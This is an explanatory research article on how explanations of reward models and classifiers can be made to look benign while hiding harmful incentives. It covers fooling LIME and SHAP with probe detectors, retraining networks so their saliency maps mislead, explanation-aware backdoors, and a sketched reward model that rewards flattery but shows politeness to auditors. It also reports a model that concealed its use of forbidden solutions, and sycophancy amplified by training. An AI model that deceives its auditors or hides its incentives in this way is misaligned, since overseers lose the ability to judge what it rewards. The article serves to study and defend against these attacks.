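# Can explanations of reward models be made to look benign while hiding harmful incentives?

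## Reward models, explanations of them, and ways an explanation can mislead

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an AI system, called the policy, which is trained on those scores. For a chatbot, the reward model takes a user's prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

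The policy learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly, so a flaw in the reward model becomes an incentive. A score alone doesn't show why a response received it. Researchers have therefore built explanations of reward models, which range from highlighted words to written reasons, and a developer may rely on one when deciding whether a reward model is fit to use in training. If the explanation looks benign but the scores reward something harmful, the developer may approve a reward model that should have been rejected.

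A reward model might give high scores to flattery while its explanation lists politeness. Flattery here means both unearned praise and agreement with the user's mistakes, which *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats as separate habits because a chatbot can have either without the other. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example, using a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain response mentions the research, and the flattering one opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" A reviewer who reads "politeness" would probably approve the reward model, and a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to tell people they are right when they are wrong.

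### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training data for a reward model usually consists of pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better; call the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952, turns scores into a probability that y⁺ wins: σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices probable, which means lowering the average over all pairs of the loss

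−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One response warmly agrees, another politely corrects the user, and the annotator picks the first. If the reward model scores them 2.1 and 0.4, the gap is 1.7, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.85 and the loss is 0.17. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.15 and the loss 1.87, and training would push strongly to raise the flattering answer's score and lower the correction's.

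The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. The loss also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response. They may have liked the warmth or shared the misconception, and a reward model that learned to reward either one would fit this pair equally well.

### How a policy learns from the scores

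Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for the whole procedure, and its second half trains the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as the highest expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the ideal case the solution has a simple form:

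π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)).

Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If the starting policy agrees with the Great Wall mistake 20% of the time and politely corrects it otherwise, training on the scores above raises the share of flattering answers to 58% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. A developer can also skip training, draw N responses and keep the highest-scoring one. With N = 16, this gives the flattering answer 97% of the time.

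So a modest preference in the reward model can become a dominant habit in the policy. A preference for flattery is common in real reward models, though how often it appears varies widely with the model and the test. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Keeping the best of N responses increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as their theory predicts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favored the user's wrong answer more than 24% of the time, even on questions that the model got right when the user suggested nothing. The worst model did so 63% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are more mixed.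 Their four reward models chose flattering rewrites about as often as people did, while three commercial language models acting as judges chose them 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

Much of the theory of rewards comes from tasks with many steps, such as a robot crossing a room. The situation at each step is a state s, in which the policy picks an action a and the world moves to a next state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition, and the reward function gives it a score r(s, a, s′). The return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81. The goal is a policy with the highest expected return. A chatbot's answer fits the same scheme as a single step, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

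### Kinds of explanation

A developer could skip explanations, train a policy and watch what it does. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that this is expensive, and that a badly behaved policy leaves open whether the reward or the training was at fault. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, add that a goal may be much simpler to understand than the means of reaching it. The main ways of looking at the reward model directly, some of which researchers first developed for image and tabular classifiers, are these:

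- A feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a word, a number for how much that part contributed to the output.
- A saliency map draws such numbers as a heat map, often using the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part changes slightly.
- A feature visualization is an image that a computer search builds to excite one part of a network as strongly as possible, and that people read as a picture of what the part detects.
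- A canonical form is one standard representative for all the reward functions that count as equivalent.
- A plot charts the reward across states or over time, sometimes after software has simplified it.
- Labelled features break the model's internal activity into components with short names, such as "politeness".
- Written reasons are text that a language model produces before it gives its score or preference.
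- A counterfactual rewrite changes a response in one respect, to see whether the score moves.

### What it means to fool an explanation

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and described attacks on explanations in a common notation, where f is a model, x is an input and g(f, x) is the explanation. In the most common attack, someone alters x so slightly that no person would notice, and the explanation changes drastically while the output f(x) stays about the same. In another attack, which they list as "full disguise", the output changes but the explanation doesn't.

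A reward model that rewards flattery can end up with a "politeness" label in two ways. A developer might start with an accurate explanation that highlights "absolutely right" and retrain the model until the explanation highlights "please" instead, without changing any scores. Or a model that did reward politeness might drift toward rewarding flattery while its explanation stays the same.

Unlike a classifier, a reward model matters for what a policy learns from its output, rather than for the output itself. Some changes to a reward function, such as potential shaping, leave the best policies unchanged. In a less clear-cut case, Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. A saliency map suggested that the function did not use the picture of the grid before each move, which the correct rule needs. Handmade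 inputs confirmed that it had learned to give a low score if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This rule agrees with the correct one on ordinary transitions because an agent standing on the goal covers it.

In a new grid with two goals, the learned reward function's scores were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues then describe a hypothetical object that removes every goal from the grid. The learned function would send the agent straight to it, and the agent would earn a true return of zero. An explanation of a reward model must therefore be judged by the behaviour it lets people predict, including on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model ordinarily receives.

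### Plausible and faithful

Why would anyone believe the "politeness" explanation? Consider a full set of invented scores for the Great Wall prompt:

| | Agrees with the mistake | Corrects the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Curt | 1.8 | 0.1 |

In this example, the reward model adds 1.7 points for agreement and 0.3 for politeness. If the reviewer sees only polite agreements compared with curt corrections, politeness can explain every result. That explanation fails only when a curt agreement is compared with a polite correction, which is rarer. The agreement then scores 1.8 and the correction 0.4.

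*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of a reward model names what actually changes the score. The two properties are independent. For example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they describe the model at all. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because the raters don't know how the model works and so can't check the explanations against it. They also argue for assessing how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since an explanation is simpler than the model and must lose something.

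One way to put a number on this is to check whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did so for 18 language models that explained their own answers to two-way questions, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

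(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions improve from 80% to 86% correct, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations were informative. But 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but had the car swerve when the sexes were swapped.

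These percentages come from models explaining their own answers, so they are not rates for reward models, but the same test is easy to apply to them. An observer who believes the explanation "politeness" will wrongly predict that the reward model scores the polite correction above the curt agreement.

### Who can cause the mismatch

Someone who controls only the inputs, such as a contractor who supplies sample responses for an audit, can't change what the reward model rewards, but they can reword the samples so that the explanation highlights harmless words. Someone who controls the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, can change the model itself. They can retrain it to behave well only on the inputs that the explanation method uses to test it. Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier this way that looked fair under two popular attribution methods.

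People without access to a reward model can still manipulate it through its training data. An annotation firm or a contributor to a public dataset could add comparisons that favor flattery whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. An audit whose prompts lack the phrase would not reveal this preference. Baniecki and Biecek class such triggers as backdoors, one form of which is "full disguise".

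The person who writes the audit report may be able to mislead readers without any technical access, because a single decision often has many true explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose model rejects Alice for a loan. Bob truthfully tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been accepted if she were a man, and Bob's stated rule, to prefer the explanation with the fewest changes, should have selected that explanation. Hinns and colleagues found such selection hard to detect even for an auditor with full access to the procedure, because legitimate choices of method and settings often changed the explanations more than the cheating did. Bob can also choose his rule afterwards to suit the explanation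 he wants. A report on the flattery model could mislead in the same way by printing only the rewrites in which politeness changed the score.

X hacking, which means searching through defensible models until one yields the desired explanation, requires even less malice. *X Hacking* (2024) attributes it to "unscrupulous or inexperienced" analysts. Ordinary training can also produce a mismatch between a model's explanations and its behaviour without anyone trying to deceive. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing that also contained a shortcut, such as a coloured patch that gave away the answer. Penalizing the networks for attributions outside the clothing raised the share that fell on it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy once the patch stopped being informative rose by at most 1.6 points.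 The penalty had mostly improved the explanations while the networks still relied on the shortcut. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points.

Written explanations face a similar pressure when a reward model grades them, because it scores only the text and not the process that produced it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a language model maths problems with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. Its accuracy fell by 18.1 points when the relevant solution was swapped for an unrelated one, which shows that it used them anyway. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses in which the model acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

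An explanation can describe an incentive to flatter in favourable terms. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people's choices in three public datasets favour validating responses only weakly, and often most strongly where the user is right. A reward model could learn from those sound judgements to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The researchers also had language models grade responses using instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. A small model trained on those grades agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on grades from instructions that played down the same values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still,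 such instructions could encourage flattery even if they were written sincerely. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, similarly summarized what one public reward model favours as "friendly, validating, or engaged conversational framing". They flag a possible link to flattery, which a reader could easily miss from the label alone.

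## A biased classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked fair

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided every real case by race or gender alone. LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution tools, usually attributed the decisions to harmless features.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP each explain one output of a model without using its internals. They make many altered copies of the input, called probes, run the model on them, and fit a simple formula, g, to the results. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the input's features, and the weights are the explanation.

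LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, looks for the formula that minimizes

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² · π(x′) + Ω(g),

where f is the model and the sum runs over the probes x′. The squared term penalizes g for missing the model's output. The factor π(x′) gives more weight to probes that resemble the original input, and Ω(g) counts the features that g uses, which keeps the explanation short. For a table of numbers, LIME makes probes by adding random noise to each value. For text it usually deletes words and highlights those whose removal moves the output most, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes.

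SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, calculates its weights using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each feature's weight, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. SHAP replaces absent features with values from a set of background records. The Shapley values always add up to the output for the real input minus the average output for the background records, a property called local accuracy.

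Suppose a chatbot answers the Great Wall question with "Thanks for asking! You're absolutely right, you can see it from the Moon," and a reward model gives the answer a score of 2.1. The score is 0.4 without the agreement, 1.8 without the thanks and 0.1 without either. The formula 0.1 + 0.3 × thanks + 1.7 × agreement fits all four scores exactly, so both tools would attribute 1.7 points to agreement and 0.3 to thanks. That explanation is faithful, but three of the four scores it relies on are for edited versions of the answer that the chatbot never wrote.

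### A classifier with two rules

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier f for decisions such as bail or credit. A regulator can query the classifier but can't open it. The company therefore submits a different classifier, e, which combines f with an innocuous rule ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real people get the biased decision. The probes get the innocuous one, and since LIME and SHAP learn mostly from probes, they describe ψ.

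The trick depends on recognizing probes, which turned out to be easy. Adding noise to each column of a criminal record separately produces combinations that no real defendant has. When Slack and colleagues compressed real records and LIME's probes to two dimensions and plotted them, the two groups looked very different. They built a detector by training a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to tell real records from altered copies of them.

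The experiments used three datasets. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the classifier labelled as high or low risk for reoffending. Communities and Crime describes American communities, and German Credit describes loan applicants. The biased rule used only the sensitive feature. The innocuous rule used a decoy feature. In the first two datasets, the decoy was an invented column unrelated to race. In German Credit, it was the size of loan payments relative to income. A harder version used two decoys, and the innocuous rule's answer depended on whether exactly one of them was present.

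The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack worked. An attack on LIME worked if the decoy became the top feature, and an attack on SHAP worked if the sensitive feature no longer ranked first. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased rule on real data.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision as biased rule |
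|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 people) | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

LIME did badly at detecting the bias. For one COMPAS defendant, its weight on race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the whole 0.42 shifted to the decoy feature. Two decoys fooled LIME about as well as one, and the classifiers built to fool it made the same decisions as the biased rule on every real case.

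SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME, partly because of local accuracy, the requirement that its attributions add up to the classifier's decision on the real record. The biased rule made that decision. When no single decoy feature determines the classifier's output on the probes, SHAP spreads the credit over several features, and race more often remains the top-ranked feature.

Fooling SHAP also made the company's classifier less biased. An innocuous rule unrelated to race agrees with the biased rule about half the time by chance, so if the classifier departed from the biased rule in 25% of communities, the innocuous rule was probably deciding about half of them. But the size of this reduction in bias isn't fixed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on the same dataset with somewhat different settings and got 97–99%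 agreement with the biased rule.

The disguise depends on how well the detector recognizes probes. Slack and colleagues tested COMPAS detectors of varying quality, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a detector misses probes or raises false alarms. Against LIME, the attack needed a fairly good detector, but it worked almost completely above an F1 of about 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race entirely. SHAP's probes are harder to detect because they include values from the background records. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, detectors were 99% accurate on LIME's probes and 71–85% accurate on SHAP's.

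The attack still worked when Slack and colleagues tried several distance measures and neighbourhood sizes for LIME and several background sets for SHAP. Switching tools would help a regulator more than changing these settings, because classifiers built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A company could presumably train its detector on both kinds of probe, with some further loss of accuracy.

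### Attempts to repair the explanations

Carmichael and Scheirer's defence looks for probes that get surprising answers. The auditor collects ordinary records, runs the classifier on them and finds the 15 that are most similar to each probe. The probe then receives the score

d_other / (d_other + d_same),

where d_same is its distance to neighbours that got the same decision and d_other its distance to those that got the opposite one. Distances of 1 and 3 give 0.75, which is unremarkable, while 3 and 1 give 0.25. If every neighbour got the opposite decision, the score is 0. A disguised classifier produces many low scores because it judges the probes by one rule and their neighbours by another.

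The auditor can use these scores to detect an attack, by comparing the scores of probes with those of real records, or to repair the explanation, by replacing suspicious probes with new ones. Detection worked in every experiment without false alarms, but the margin for LIME was narrow. The measure of suspicion reached 0.11 for one honest classifier and was as low as 0.12 for two disguised ones, so an auditor would have to set a threshold between those values without knowing them. The margin for SHAP was much wider, with honest classifiers at 0.00 or below and disguised ones at 0.12 or above. The repair usually exposed the sensitive feature again. It fell short for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race ranked second more often after the repair but did not rank first more often.

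The defence needs many queries and realistic records, which can be hard to collect. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test it against a company that uses the disguise only some of the time. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) later confirmed that the detection method flags the two-rule disguise on four datasets. The method missed a network they had trained to hide its reliance on a feature without switching rules, an attack that targets gradients rather than probes.

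*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) proposes multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The paper reproduces the COMPAS results and reports that this combination identified race reliably until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, then got worse more gradually than LIME. But its detectors were built against LIME or SHAP separately, and the paper acknowledges that a fair comparison needs one built against the combination. The combination will also miss race if an attack drives LIME's weight on it to zero, as in the example above, because the product is then zero.

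Most of the other defences Baniecki and Biecek list are meant to make the probes more realistic, for instance by drawing them from a statistical model of the data. This seems the more promising direction, since the disguise depends on the probes differing from real data.

### The same trick on a reward model

No published study appears to have fooled LIME or SHAP on a reward model in this way. The closest work is probably *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which examines reward models with a backdoor planted through their training data. When the prompt asks which US state produces the most peaches, such a model scores the correct answer, California, above Georgia. Adding the word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt reverses that preference. The study shows that a reward model can contain a switch between two sets of preferences, but it doesn't try to disguise any explanation. To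 copy Slack and colleagues' attack, someone would have to make the switch respond to signs of probing instead of a code word.

In a downloadable reward model, the switch would probably have to be in the weights. A regulator who can only query a classifier won't notice a separate detector attached to it, but a developer who downloads a reward model can inspect it and see one.

People already use LIME and SHAP on reward models. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied both by masking words, then used the results to divide each response's score among its words during training. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with Shapley values for words, phrases or sentences, replacing omitted text with blank spaces. Both papers prove that dividing the score this way leaves the best policy unchanged. A disguised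 reward model would therefore cause training to credit the wrong words without changing which complete answer scores highest.

Text with words missing is at least as easy to recognize as a criminal record with noise added. Someone could build a reward model that rewards flattery in complete responses but only politeness in responses with words missing. In the Great Wall example, a response with words missing would score 0.4 if it contains the thanks and 0.1 if it doesn't, whether or not it agrees with the user. Because LIME would test the model almost entirely on such responses, its explanation would attribute the score to politeness.

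SHAP's scores must add up to the full 2.1 points, so it has to divide the missing 1.7 among the parts of the response. Suppose there are 20 parts, including the agreement and the thanks. The extra 1.7 points appear only when the last part is added. Each part comes last in one-twentieth of the possible orders, so each receives 0.085. The thanks gets 0.385 in total and the agreement gets 0.085, the same as any filler word. In a longer response, each part's share of the 1.7 would be even smaller.

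A real detector would make mistakes, especially on nearly complete text. People and chatbots drop words too, so a probe with one word missing may look like an ordinary response with a typo. LIME gives such probes extra weight because they are close to the original. SHAP also weights them heavily. If a response is split into 20 parts, the probes missing one part have about five times the total weight of the probes missing ten.

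The disguise can still work when the detector makes a fair number of errors. If the detector mistakes every text with up to three missing parts for a real response, SHAP's value for the agreement rises to 0.34, still below the 0.37 for the thanks. The agreement ranks first only if the detector also mistakes texts with four missing parts for real responses. These numbers depend on the invented scores, and a larger reward for flattery would be exposed by fewer errors.

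### Would training expose the hidden incentive?

Reward models may be harder to disguise than classifiers. A bail classifier scores roughly the same kinds of defendants every month, whereas a reward model scores responses from a policy that changes as the reward model trains it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how these responses gradually stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the policy may come to favor outputs that were rare or absent in the original data. If the disguise stops the reward model from favoring flattery in any unusual text, it also removes the hidden incentive once the policy drifts into such text.

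This argument has some merit, but it leaves out why policies drift. Training moves a policy toward higher scores, and under this disguise flattery scores higher in ordinary text. In the example, a complete flattering answer scores 2.1 in ordinary text and 0.4 in a form that triggers the innocent rule. Ideal training multiplies a response's original probability by e^(βr), so at β = 2 the 1.7-point gap multiplies the odds of the ordinary version over the other by e^3.4, or about 30. The hidden reward would therefore tend to keep the policy writing ordinary text, where that reward applies.

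The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to ordinary text. If a developer skips training and just keeps the best of several responses, the policy never changes, so drift offers no protection in that case.

Drift would remove the incentive only if unusual text scored well for some other reason, and sometimes it does. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find meaningless text that a leading reward model scores highly. Text from their two methods averaged 33.6 and 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, averaged −3.4, so being unusual wasn't enough to earn a high score.

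The method shows that a reward model can give very high scores to text far from normal language. It scrambled the language models' output before scoring it and applied no KL penalty, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to such text. A policy that learned to produce this text might stop flattering people, but only because it was writing nonsense.

A careful attacker could also avoid the problem by narrowing the innocent rule so that the reward model behaves well only on text with gaps or masks, rather than on everything unusual. A policy drifting toward longer and more enthusiastic answers would never trigger this rule, so the model would keep rewarding flattery. But an auditor can more easily evade a narrow rule, just as SHAP exposed the classifiers built to fool LIME. An attacker who doesn't know which tool the auditor will use has to choose between a narrow rule that misses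 some probes and a broader one that gives up some of the harmful incentive.

The gap that Slack and colleagues exploited probably exists in reward models too, and drift seems a weak safeguard. Whether someone could train the switch into a reward model without damaging its ordinary scores is an open question.

LIME and SHAP can mislead about reward models even when nobody has tampered with them. A reward model is trained on complete responses, and this training doesn't determine how it should score half a sentence. Its scores for fragments may therefore be poor evidence of why it scored the whole response highly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that scoring partial text requires care. Ideally, they write, one would keep the chosen parts fixed, let the policy write the rest and average the resulting scores. This would take more computation than inserting blanks, but every probe would be a response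 the policy might produce.

Carmichael and Scheirer's defence could be easier to apply here in one respect, because a developer can generate as many ordinary responses as needed. But it requires a sensible measure of distance between texts, and a fragment may have no close neighbours among complete answers. An undisguised reward model's scores for fragments might then look as suspicious as a disguised one's.

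Rewriting a response instead of deleting words from it avoids leaving fragments. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared ways of altering important words in text given to language models, including deleting them, masking them and having another model replace them. The replacements consistently produced text that resembled the models' normal inputs. Researchers already use rewrites to check explanations of reward models. A switch that detects missing words would not react to a fluent rewrite, but an attacker who knew which model the auditor used for rewriting could try to train the switch to recognize that model's style.

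## Networks retrained so that their saliency maps mislead

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which a model designed to deceive can learn to recognize. Most saliency maps avoid this problem because they start from the real input and measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in it. But a developer can make these maps misleading by retraining the network, often with little loss of accuracy.

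### How saliency maps work

The simplest saliency map of a model f shows its gradient, the list of rates ∂f/∂xᵢ at which the output changes with each part of the input. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, produces all of these rates. The parts of an image are its pixels. A language model first turns each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in those numbers.

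Raw gradients are noisy, so researchers have developed variants. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of an image network, which gives a coarser map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units that produced it, working back one layer at a time to the pixels.

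### Same scores, different maps

Suppose a reward model represents each response as a few numbers. Let x₁ be 1 if the response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₃ be 1 if the response is polite and 0 if it is curt. (x₂ is the response's length, which this example doesn't use.) In the training data, all the responses that agree with the mistake are polite and all those that correct it are curt, so x₁ always equals x₃.

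On this data, a reward model that computes 5x₁ gives the same scores as one that computes 5x₃. Both give 5 to a polite agreement and 0 to a curt correction, and both have a loss of 0.007 when the annotator prefers the agreement. But their gradients with respect to (x₁, x₃) are (5, 0) and (0, 5), so one saliency map highlights agreement and the other highlights politeness. A model that computes 5x₁ + c(x₃ − x₁) also gives these scores for any value of c, because x₁ and x₃ are always equal in this data. Its gradient is (5 − c, c), so c can be chosen to produce any other split between the two features.

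*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses this freedom to disguise an imaginary bank's loan model. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, which its gradient reveals. The bank then adds a feature for taxes paid, which are always 40% of income, and adds the term 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the formula. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient now shows weights of 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look trivial.

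Neural networks offer far more room for this, because real data usually covers only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static. If the data varies in only d independent directions out of D, training fixes the gradient only in those d directions. Anders and colleagues proved that for any model and any target map, another model exists that gives identical outputs on the data and has nearly the target map. With maps scaled to values between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most d/D. If small colour images with 3,072 values varied in 50 directions, the error would be at most about 0.016.

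### Retraining a network to change its map

The theorem shows that such a model exists, and ordinary training can find a good approximation to it. The developer adds a term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_explanation.

L_task is the usual loss, which keeps the outputs accurate. L_explanation measures how far the map is from the one the developer wants, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. Honest developers use the same formula, and the clothing classifiers described earlier, whose maps improved much more than their reasoning did, had a penalty of this kind. When Anders and colleagues used the formula to make the maps of three image classifiers show the number 42, the maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

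Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a lazy developer who discovers that his income predictor relies on race and sex, and hides this instead of fixing it. They retrained a classifier built on real income data to do the same, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) stopped highlighting either feature while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

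Heo and colleagues also retrained three large image networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In one experiment, they tried to move the highlighted area to the border of every picture. In another, they tried to swap the maps for the elephant and the fire truck in pictures containing both. The table shows how often each manipulation met the success thresholds they chose, and how often the network's top guess was right.

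| Network | Map | Original accuracy | Moved to border | Accuracy after | Swapped (elephant / fire truck) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 1.0% / 70.0% | 71.2% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 72.4% | 87.5% | 71.8% | 94.5% / 95.0% | 71.3% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 76.1% | 97.3% | 74.2% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 75.9% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 76.1% | 83.2% | 73.0% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 74.7% |
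| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 74.4% | 81.8% | 73.7% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 74.4% | 26.6% | 72.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 71.9% |

Moving the map to a useless place was easier than pointing it at a specific wrong object, which almost never worked on DenseNet121. To check whether retrained networks had really come to rely on the border, Heo and colleagues tested a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to play down the most important pixels in its map. They disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how much the prediction weakened. Following the original map's order affected the retrained network almost exactly as it had affected the original one. Following the new map's order weakened the prediction less than a random order did. The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new map was wrong.

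The same method can target a single sensitive feature. *You Shouldn’t Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) retrained classifiers with a penalty on their gradient with respect to gender, race, age or marital status. Before retraining, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people in one income dataset. After retraining, it did so for about 29. Gender also fell in the rankings of the other five methods tested, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

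This retraining degraded the classifiers more than it did in the image experiments. Across ten combinations of dataset and feature, test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, and 7–19% of the predictions changed. A regulator who had kept the original model's decisions would notice the difference. The retrained classifiers were more accurate than classifiers trained with the hidden feature held constant, so they were still using it. Their fairness improved on some measures and datasets and worsened on others, with no consistent pattern, so the feature's low importance score was almost useless for judging fairness.

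A developer can also make the map mislead only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) demonstrates this with a small image classifier retrained to respond to a white square in the picture. The square made the classifier label images as automobiles with a success rate of at least 99.8%. The map still resembled the original network's map for the same picture without the square, more closely with Grad-CAM than with raw gradients. On pictures without the square, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 90.9–91.9%, compared with 91.9% for the original.

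The disguised backdoor defeated Februus, a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find suspicious patches and then paints over them. Februus cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6%, but the disguised one still worked at least 99.9% of the time because the Grad-CAM map never highlighted its trigger square.

### Smoothing and projection

Maps can also change when nobody touches the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly, so that the network's output stayed about the same but its map became that of a cat. Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs that produce one particular output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. For gradients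 scaled to length 1, they proved that

change in the map ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface.

Many networks are built from functions with kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proposed rounding off the kinks when computing the map, without changing the network's predictions. SmoothGrad, an older method, has a similar effect by averaging the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. Both methods recovered the original maps from the altered pictures and were substantially harder to manipulate directly. Rounding takes much less computation than SmoothGrad because it needs only one pass through the network.

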